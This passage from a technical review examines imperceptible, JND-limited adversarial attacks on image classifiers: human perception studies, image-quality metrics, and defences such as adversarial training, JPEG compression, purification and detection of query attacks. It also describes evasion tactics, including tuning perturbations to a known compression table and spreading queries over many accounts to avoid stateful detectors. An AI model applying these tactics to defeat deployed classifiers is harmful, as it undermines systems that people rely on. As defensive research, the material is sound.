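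At the same bound of 8 levels, people flagged over 80% of the images in one study and 27.4% in the other. The studies used different attacks, which can affect detection, as the second test by Zhao and colleagues showed. Detection was also easier for the bird photographs because participants first saw labelled examples of clean and altered images, and because they saw five versions of each photograph and could compare them from memory. Four fifths of the images were altered, which may also have encouraged people to answer "altered" when unsure.

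The false-alarm rate would help to separate these explanations, but Redgrave and Czajka plot it without stating the number. If people flagged 80% of the altered images and 10% of the clean ones, they actually saw about 78% of the changes, by the same correction as before. If they flagged 40% of the clean ones, they saw about 67%.

### Equivalence instead of no difference

Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) used a stricter standard in *SCOOTER*. They studied unrestricted attacks, which recolour or partly redraw an image without limiting the p-norm of the change. The 346 participants each rated 50 clean and 50 altered images, one at a time, from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). To take part, people had to pass a colour-vision test and pick out the modified image in at least five of six practice pairs. Further checks during the study caught inattentive participants.

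Most experiments look for a significant difference between two groups. That method doesn't suit a claim of invisibility, because a small or careless study may find no difference even if there is one. Fazlija and colleagues instead required evidence that the average ratings of clean and altered images lay within 0.2 points of each other. They based this margin on how much the average for clean images varied in simulations that drew on their first three experiments. All six attacks failed:

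| Attack | Main change | Altered images | Clean images | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPP | Sharpened edges, distorted background | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 |
| ACA | Whole image redrawn | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 |
| SemanticAdv | Hue and saturation | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 |
| DiffAttack | Background edges and textures | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 |
| cAdv | Patches of colour | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 |
| Natural Color Fool | Strong recolouring | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 |

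Even the smallest gap is more than five times the margin. The target was an adversarially trained ResNet-50, so the attacks may have needed larger changes than they would against an ordinary network. The table also doesn't predict how visible the faint, spread-out changes that a JND map allows would be, because these attacks make a different kind of change. Earlier papers had presented attacks of this kind as imperceptible, so the results show how badly a claim of invisibility can fail when someone tests it.

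Clean images received an average rating of about 1 at best, halfway between "unsure" and "definitely real". In the session with AdvPP, the least visible attack, their average fell to 0.59, and participants took longer to complete the study. Subtle attacks apparently made people more suspicious of clean images too. Researchers therefore have to measure the false-alarm rate with the same viewers in the same session, rather than take it from another experiment.

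Of these studies, only the one by Wang, Feng and colleagues used JND-limited images, and they asked participants about image quality. The claim that people can't see such changes therefore rests mainly on the JND thresholds.

### Why changes within the thresholds can show

The frequency thresholds apply to one pattern at a time. Suppose that an attack changes all 64 coefficients in a block by half their thresholds. If errors in different patterns combine by the fourth-power rule that Watson uses for errors in different blocks, the total is

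$$\left(64 \times 0.5^4\right)^{1/4} = 4^{1/4} = 1.41$$

thresholds. Each change is too faint to see reliably on its own, but together they are 41% above the visibility threshold.

The rule makes sense if a viewer has a separate chance of noticing each pattern. Let the chance of noticing a pattern at $d$ times its threshold be

$$P(d) = 1 - 2^{-d^4}.$$

This gives a 50% chance of noticing a pattern at the threshold, but only 4% at half the threshold. The viewer misses the whole perturbation only by missing all 64 patterns. If each is at half its threshold and the chances are independent, the probability of that is $2^{-64/16} = 2^{-4}$, or 6%. The viewer therefore has a 94% chance of noticing something, even though the chance of noticing each pattern is only 4%.

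To keep the total at one threshold, each coefficient could change by only 35% of its own limit. Over an area of 16 by 16 blocks, the same rule divides this by 4, to 9%. A perturbation that covers the whole picture could therefore be visible even if every change is far below its JND.

These numbers depend heavily on the exponent, and applying Watson's value of 4 to 64 different patterns is an extrapolation. With an exponent $p$, the total for a single block is $0.5 \times 64^{1/p}$. An exponent of 6 gives exactly one threshold, and a very large exponent gives 0.5, so the patterns are no more visible together than one alone. The patterns may also partly mask each other, which would make the perturbation harder to see than the sum suggests.

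A JND multiplier above 1 makes the problem worse because the pooled total rises in proportion to the multiplier. The spatial attack by Wang, Feng and colleagues uses multipliers of 2.2 to 2.35. In the example, doubling every change raises the total from 1.41 thresholds to 2.83.

Viewing distance also matters, because anyone suspicious of an image is likely to move closer or zoom in, which lowers the thresholds for detecting fine patterns. Wang, Feng and colleagues invite readers to zoom in on part of a photograph to see the noise from an ordinary attack. Noise that a model predicts will be invisible at 60 cm may also become visible when a viewer zooms in.

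The spatial attack uses one greyscale map for all three colour channels, so a single sign step moves red, green and blue each up or down by the same amount. Of the eight possible combinations, six tint the pixel, and only all up and all down leave the colour balance unchanged. The eye blurs fine colour speckle, so opposite tints in neighbouring pixels largely cancel out, but a tint shared by a whole group of pixels remains.

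### Scoring an attack with its own yardstick

Most papers on attacks use image quality measures instead of human viewers to judge whether changes are visible. This becomes circular when the measure resembles the rule that limited the attack. An attack that searches for a high score finds some changes that people miss, but it also finds changes that score well even though people can see them.

In *Perceptually Constrained Adversarial Attacks*, Hameed and György (2021) used SSIM both to limit an attack and to compare its images with those of the elastic net attack, which keeps the l1 and l2 norms small. In one example, both attacks altered a handwritten 3 by almost the same amount in the l1, l2 and l-infinity norms, but the SSIM was 0.58 for the new attack and 0.39 for the elastic net attack. An attack designed to keep SSIM high would be expected to win on SSIM, so the printed images are better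 evidence than the scores. The 3 is still easy to read in the new attack's image but nearly destroyed in the elastic net attack's.

With JND maps and FSIMc, the overlap is only partial. FSIMc compares how steeply brightness changes at each point. If the steepness is $G_1$ in the original and $G_2$ in the altered image, the match is

$$S_G = \frac{2G_1G_2 + 160}{G_1^2 + G_2^2 + 160}.$$

Noise that raises the steepness from 0 to 10 on a smooth wall lowers the match to 0.62, while a rise from 80 to 90 in gravel leaves it at 0.99. A spatial JND map also allows more noise where brightness changes steeply, so it tends to improve this part of the score whether or not its thresholds are right.

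FSIMc also gives little weight to some changes that people can see. It weights each point by how much it looks like an edge or other feature, so noise in a clear sky has little effect on the score. This may be why viewers preferred the spatial JND version of FGSM to ordinary MIM when the two had almost the same FSIMc. The JND map had removed noise from smooth areas, where people notice it but it has little effect on FSIMc. Colour also has little effect, because FSIMc raises the colour match to the power of 0.03, so even a match of 0.5 lowers the score at that point by only 2%. FSIMc is therefore a poor check on an attack that limits colour changes with a greyscale map.

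SSIM averages scores over windows of the image, so it can hide local damage. If 5% of the windows drop to 0.3 and the rest stay at 1, the average is still 0.965. SSIM also penalises changes that nobody would mind. Citing earlier work, Hameed and György point out that measures of this kind can't handle rotations or shifts, so moving a photograph by one pixel can lower its score even though it looks the same.

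NIQE scores a picture without comparing it with the original, so the score doesn't show whether anyone has changed the picture. An unaltered but noisy photograph can score worse than a smooth, altered one. NIQE also doesn't detect changes to colour alone, because it compares the statistics of a greyscale copy with those of natural photographs.

LPIPS may overstate how visible adversarial noise is, because it relies on a neural network's internal features, which the noise is designed to disturb. If an attacker includes LPIPS in the search, LPIPS may instead understate visibility, because the attack may find visible changes that barely affect those features. The developers of LPIPS fitted it to people's judgements of which of two distorted patches looked closer to an original, which measure similarity rather than whether people can see a difference.

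None of the four standard formulas takes viewing distance as an input, and none has a score that marks the limit of visibility. Researchers who want a cutoff have to set it themselves, usually by looking at a few images.

Fazlija and colleagues checked how well automatic measures agreed with their participants' ratings. Of 15 measures that compare an altered image with its original, TOPIQ agreed best. Its rank correlation with the human ratings still rarely exceeded 0.3, where 1 would be perfect agreement, and it was close to zero for three of the six attacks. Measures that compare whole collections of images did worse. The Fréchet distance, which is popular for evaluating generated images, ranked Natural Color Fool as the best attack, although people found it the easiest to spot.

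They also tried GPT-4o, a vision-language model from 2024, in place of human viewers. It rated about 89% to 95% of the images from four attacks as modified, but only 29% of those from AdvPP. On average, it rated the AdvPP images as real, while people rated them as modified. An automatic judge can therefore detect a crude attack, but GPT-4o was least reliable on AdvPP, the subtlest attack.

### A test that would settle the matter

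A direct test would run the same strong base attack on the same photographs, once with a uniform bound and once with a JND map, at equal success rates. It would also include weaker versions of the JND attack, with multipliers from about 0.1 upwards, to find when people stop seeing the change.

In the comparison test, each viewer would see the original at the top of the screen, with an exact copy and the altered version below it. The exact copy serves as the clean control, and the viewer would have to choose the altered version. Each viewer should see each photograph only once, so that memory can't help, and there should be no time limit.

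The screen needs calibration, which means measuring how much light it gives off at each grey level. Viewers should sit at the distance the JND model assumes. A second round at half that distance would show what happens when people zoom in. A colour-vision test beforehand would check that viewers can see a tint.

The scores at each multiplier would then test the model's thresholds. If viewers reach 75% at a multiplier of about 1, the thresholds hold for whole perturbations as well as for single patterns. If they reach it well below 1, pooling does occur, and attacks have to be much weaker than the JND map allows to stay hidden.

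Researchers would also need enough trials to claim that changes are invisible at a given multiplier. With 100 trials and 52% correct, the margin of error extends to about 62%, so viewers could still be seeing a quarter of the changes. If the true score is 50%, researchers need about 620 independent trials for an 80% chance of showing that viewers see fewer than 10% of the changes. Repeated answers from one person or about one photograph aren't fully independent, so studies that use them need more trials.

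A separate group should do the flagging test, with half the images clean. This test could run cheaply online, as Fazlija and colleagues put the cost of a study with 50 valid participants at about £215. The comparison test needs a laboratory, because online viewers sit at unknown distances from uncalibrated screens.

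## What do JND-limited attacks mean for defence?

The standard defence is adversarial training, which attacks a network while it learns and teaches it to give the right label anyway. If $f_\theta$ is the network with weights $\theta$ and $\mathcal{L}$ is its error, training solves

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S(x)} \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)\Big],$$

where $S(x)$ is the set of changes that the defender prepares for. A uniform bound puts every change of up to $\varepsilon$ per pixel value into this set. A JND bound puts in every change of up to $c J_i$, so the set differs from picture to picture.

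The usual training bound of 8 levels is looser than the JND limit in some parts of an image and tighter in others. At a multiplier of 1, the spatial formulas allow changes of up to 3 levels on a plain mid-grey wall, 8.8 in bright gravel and 20 on plain black. At the multiplier of 2.35 that Wang, Feng and colleagues used with DIM, the gravel can change by up to 20.7 levels, more than twice the training bound.

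Adversarial training can fail against changes larger than those used in training. Hameed and György trained a handwritten-digit classifier to resist changes of up to 0.3 of the brightness range. A uniform attack with that bound succeeded on 7% of the test images, while their SSIM-limited attacks succeeded on nearly all of them. The elastic net attack, which uses no vision model, succeeded on 100%, so exceeding the bound was enough to defeat the network. These were white-box attacks, which are harder to resist than black-box ones.

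A defender could widen the uniform bound until it covers the gravel, but this lowers clean accuracy, the accuracy on unaltered images. *SORA* (2026), which presents a fast method of adversarial training, reports clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 of 87.9% with a training bound of 4 levels, 79.9% with 8, 72.2% with 12 and 67.7% with 16.

Training with a wide bound also teaches the network to ignore changes that people would notice and act on. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) reports this problem at only 8 levels on the tiny pictures of CIFAR-100, where some successful attacks also changed what people saw. This evidence is preliminary, but it suggests that a uniform bound can be too loose in some places and too tight in others.

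### A test on defended networks

Deng and Karam tried their universal perturbation on networks with a defence that Borkar, Heide and Karam published in 2020. It protects against universal perturbations by regenerating the internal features that they damage. The defended networks labelled this share of images correctly:

| Network | No attack | Uniform attack | Frequency attack, all bands |
|---|---|---|---|
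| VGG-16 | 66.3% | 62.5% | 51.1% |
| ResNet-152 | 79.0% | 76.7% | 74.2% |
| GoogLeNet | 67.8% | 65.5% | 58.4% |

The frequency attack lowered accuracy by two to four times as many points as the uniform attack. The defence still stopped most of the frequency attack, which changed 93.5% of the labels on an undefended VGG-16.

The test used the version with all DCT bands, not the fainter one without the low band. The all-band version looks about as noisy as the uniform perturbation, so the test doesn't show that a less visible attack gets past the defence. The result fits that of Wang, Feng and colleagues, whose frequency version of DIM gained nearly 14 points on adversarially trained targets. In both cases the defences were less effective against noise shaped in the frequency domain, but neither experiment separates the effect of the JND thresholds from the effect of working with DCT coefficients.

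### Training against a perceptual distance

Perceptual adversarial training (PAT) goes back to Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*. They replaced the uniform bound with a limit on LPIPS, the distance between two images in a neural network's internal features. If $\phi(x)$ is the list of all these features, rescaled so that no layer dominates, the set of allowed images $\tilde{x}$ is

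$$\|\phi(\tilde{x}) - \phi(x)\|_2 \le \varepsilon.$$

Clipping can't enforce this limit, because every pixel affects many features. The LPA attack instead adds a penalty for any distance beyond $\varepsilon$ and adjusts the penalty's weight until the image is within the limit. A faster version, used for training, sets the schedule of weights in advance and lets some images exceed the limit. The features can come either from AlexNet, a separate network, or from the network being trained.

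On ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, ResNet-50 networks reached these accuracies:

| Training | Clean | Uniform attack | JPEG attack | All five attacks | LPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Uniform bound | 81.7% | 55.7% | 10.8% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| l2 bound | 75.3% | 46.1% | 56.6% | 12.3% | 0.5% |
| PAT, own features | 72.6% | 45.0% | 53.0% | 32.5% | 2.4% |
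| PAT, AlexNet features | 75.7% | 46.8% | 55.9% | 25.5% | 1.6% |

The "all five attacks" measure counted an image only if the network labelled it correctly under each of a uniform attack, an l2 attack, a JPEG attack, a bending of the image and a recolouring. PAT did best on this measure, although its training included none of the five. It lowered clean accuracy by 13 to 17 points, compared with 7 for the uniform bound.

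The JPEG attack perturbs images in the frequency domain, so it is the closest of the five to a frequency JND attack. Training with a uniform bound gave little protection against it, but training with an l2 bound worked as well as PAT. An l2 bound lets an attacker put a large change into a few DCT coefficients, so training includes such changes. PAT's advantage over l2 training came from the bending and recolouring attacks, neither of which resembles JND-limited noise, so a defender worried only about JND-limited noise might do just as well with l2 training.

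LPA still defeated the PAT networks on nearly every image, but it needs the network's gradient, so a black-box attacker would do worse. A defence based on LPIPS is also weak if an attacker can distort the measure itself. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) addresses this by using features from an adversarially trained version of CLIP, a network trained on images and captions. The adversarial training used a bound of 4 levels. The resulting measure predicted human judgements of similarity better than the original CLIP, both with and without an attack.

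Training on a JND map would be simpler than PAT. The defender would compute the map once for each training picture and clip each change to $cJ_i$, without a second network or a penalty to tune. None of the defences described here does this. The nearest is the training method of Redgrave and Czajka, who multiply each perturbation by a map of zeros and ones. The zeros block changes to the pixels that matter most for the label, which they identify from either human outlines of the object or the gradient of a trusted network. They report higher accuracy on clean images, with robustness largely intact. A JND map would replace the zeros and ones with graded limits and allow the largest changes in texture, where their map may allow none.

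More recent work prepares a network for several kinds of attack at once. Xie, He and Fang (2026), in *TaFD*, found that training against both noise and recolouring often strengthens a network against one but weakens it against the other. On CIFAR-100, a method called RAMP kept 25.5% accuracy under a uniform attack but only 2.9% under a recolouring attack. Their own network, which predicts the kind of attack from the image and then applies filters trained for that kind, kept 13.6% under the uniform attack and 37.4% under the recolouring attack.

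On CIFAR-10, their network had 93.7% accuracy on clean images, 34.4% under a uniform attack of 8 levels, and an average of 60.2% over seven attacks. Averaging the errors from all the attacks during training gave the same clean accuracy, but 26.0% under the uniform attack and 54.7% over the seven. The noise attacks in this test all used gradients, which the network's either-or choice of filters can obscure. The researchers substituted a smooth approximation for that choice, but a query attack, which needs no gradient, would be a useful further check. They did not test JND-limited noise, which might not match any kind of attack the network has learned.

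### What JPEG compression removes

JPEG stores each DCT coefficient as a whole number of steps of size $q$. Rounding causes an error of at most $q/2$, so a quantization table designed to keep errors invisible sets $q = 2t$, where $t$ is the visibility threshold. The same thresholds then limit both the attack and the compression error.

Suppose the threshold for pattern (1,3) is 6.32, which makes the step 12.64. An attack raises the coefficient by one JND:

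| Original coefficient | Stored, no attack | After the attack | Stored, with attack | Change in JNDs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 steps | 106.32 | 8 steps | 0 |
| 104 | 8 steps | 110.32 | 9 steps | 2 |

If the coefficient starts at a random place between two rounding boundaries, each outcome has a probability of one half. Compression erases half of the one-JND changes and doubles the rest. More generally, a change of size $s$ below $q$ survives with probability $s/q$ and then becomes a full step, so the average change is

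$$\frac{s}{q}\cdot q = s.$$

On average, then, the perturbation pushes the classifier as strongly after rounding as before. Rounding also raises the noise power of a one-JND perturbation from $t^2$ to $2t^2$ per coefficient, which could make the compressed picture look worse.

Compression helps the defender more than this in smooth areas, because most coefficients there start close to 0, in the middle of their rounding interval, rather than at random places, so rounding removes any change below one JND. In the gravel block described earlier, however, Watson's masking rule raised the threshold for (1,3) from 6.32 to 43.7. A change of that size is about 3.5 rounding steps, and it always survives as a change of 3 or 4 steps. A fixed compression table therefore removes the perturbation from smooth areas such as sky but leaves it in texture such as gravel, where a JND map that includes masking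 puts most of it.

An attacker who knows the table can do better still. Instead of moving every coefficient by one JND, the attacker moves only those that can cross a rounding boundary, and moves them just far enough. In the random-place model, half of the coefficients stay put and the others move by anything from 0 to $q/2$. The average noise power falls from $q^2/4$ to

$$\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{q^2}{12} = \frac{q^2}{24},$$

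a sixth as much, and the compressed picture is the same. This requires the target's exact table and block positions, which a black-box attacker may have to guess.

In experiments too, compression works until the attacker accounts for it. *Human Aligned Compression for Robust Models* (2025) describes early experiments by Dziugaite and colleagues in which JPEG made networks more robust even at a quality setting of 75. Shin and Song later replaced JPEG's rounding with a smooth approximation so that an attack could follow the gradient through the compression, and their perturbations survived JPEG. *Keep It Real* (2025) cites the same work as a warning that defenders must test compression against attackers who expect it.

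*DRIFT* (2026) reports results for JPEG compression against a very different attack, an adversarial patch that disrupts a robot's control model. Compression at quality 50 cut the attack's success rate to 2%, but an attack that included JPEG in its calculations succeeded 28.7% of the time. At quality 75 and above, the original patch still succeeded 75% to 100% of the time on two of the four sets of tasks. Without the patch, the model still completed 71% to 100% of its tasks at every quality setting from 95 down to 10, so compression did not stop the attack merely by breaking the model.

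Two query attacks have also succeeded against compression without using its gradient. Guo, Frank and Weinberger's low-frequency Boundary Attack beat a target that compressed every input, and Hameed and György report that the SSIM-guided attack by Gragnaniello and colleagues works well against JPEG. Neither attack used a JND map. If the calculation above is right, compression should weaken a JND attack more on smooth pictures than on textured ones. An experimenter could check this by sorting the test pictures by texture.

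### Purification

Compression is one form of purification, which means cleaning an image before it reaches the classifier. Other purifiers use a neural network to redraw the image. A diffusion purifier, for example, adds enough random noise to mask the perturbation, then uses an image generator to remove all the noise. Li and colleagues tested AdvAD, their nearly invisible attack, against defences that included a diffusion purifier and two other purification methods.

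Faint perturbations should be easier to remove, but a JND map makes purification harder by confining the large changes to textured areas. To remove a change of 9 levels from feathers, the purifier has to reconstruct the feathers, which could alter fine markings that may distinguish two species of bird. Xie and colleagues also say that earlier defences that filter frequencies are sensitive to their settings and often reduce accuracy on clean images. One of these, FACE, kept 93.4% clean accuracy in their CIFAR-10 test but misclassified every image under a uniform attack.

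### Human review

A reviewer who sees both the picture and the label can spot a wrong label without noticing the noise. The label "bus" on a photograph of a cat is an obvious mistake at any JND multiplier. Invisible noise helps the attacker when people see the picture without the label, or when the system acts before anyone looks.

Asking people to spot altered pictures is much less practical. In the flagging test by Zhao and colleagues, viewers caught 42% of the images altered by up to 16 levels and wrongly flagged 2% of the clean ones. If one upload in 1,000 is an attack, reviewers checking a million uploads would flag 420 attacks and 19,980 clean images, so only about one flag in 49 would be correct. Redgrave and Czajka conclude that robustness to small changes deserves more attention, since people catch some of the large ones.

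### Statistical traces

Software can measure regularities that people can't see. Li and colleagues amplified the perturbation from AdvDrop, an attack that removes detail from DCT blocks, and a clear grid appeared. The frequency attacks by Wang, Feng and colleagues and by Deng and Karam also work in 8 by 8 blocks, so they may leave a similar grid. But a detector would have to find the grid without the original picture, and ordinary JPEG files contain a grid of their own.

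A universal perturbation is easier to expose because the attacker adds the same pattern to every picture. If the brightness at a given pixel varies between photographs with a standard deviation of 60 levels, averaging 400 attacked pictures reduces that variation to $60/\sqrt{400} = 3$ levels but leaves the perturbation at full strength. Changes of 10 levels then stand out once the defender subtracts the average of many clean pictures. An attacker can prevent this by using each pattern only a few times.

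The network by Xie and colleagues can recognise the type of an attack from its frequencies, at least for types it has trained on. But an attacker can weaken this defence. When the researchers added a penalty for correct recognition to a white-box attack, the recognition rate fell further the more weight they gave the penalty. A recolouring attack that changes only lightness was an exception, because it had little freedom to change its frequencies. A JND-limited attacker who must confine changes to textured areas also has less freedom, though these tests did not measure how much.

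False alarms limit software detectors as they limit people. If one picture in 1,000 is an attack, a detector that catches 90% of attacks can wrongly flag only about one clean picture in 1,100 before more than half of its alarms are false.

### Recognising a series of queries

A query attack sends the classifier thousands of almost identical pictures, which give the defender better evidence than the faint trace in any one of them. A stateful detector keeps a fingerprint of each recent query and raises an alarm when too many match.

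A JND limit makes it easier to detect an attack by the similarity of its queries. If every query stays within $c$ JNDs of the original, no two queries can differ by more than $2c$ JNDs at any pixel. A detector could use the average brightness in each cell of a 16 by 16 grid as a simple fingerprint. In a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, each cell has 196 pixels, so independent random changes of 3 levels up or down typically shift the average by only $3/\sqrt{196}$, or about 0.2 levels, and the fingerprints stay nearly the same.

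Hiding the perturbation from people also takes more queries, up to about 22 times as many in Li and Chen's test, so the attacks that are hardest to see leave the most queries in the server's records.

Attackers can shift, crop or brighten each query to change its fingerprint, but this makes the answers noisier. They can also spread the queries over many accounts. If an account can send 50 similar pictures before the detector raises an alarm, an attack of 12,000 queries needs 240 accounts, unless the detector compares queries across accounts. Lowering the 50-picture limit would catch more attackers, but it would also flag honest users, such as the owner of a fixed camera that sends nearly identical frames all day.

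A transfer attack avoids the problem altogether, because the target receives only a single picture.
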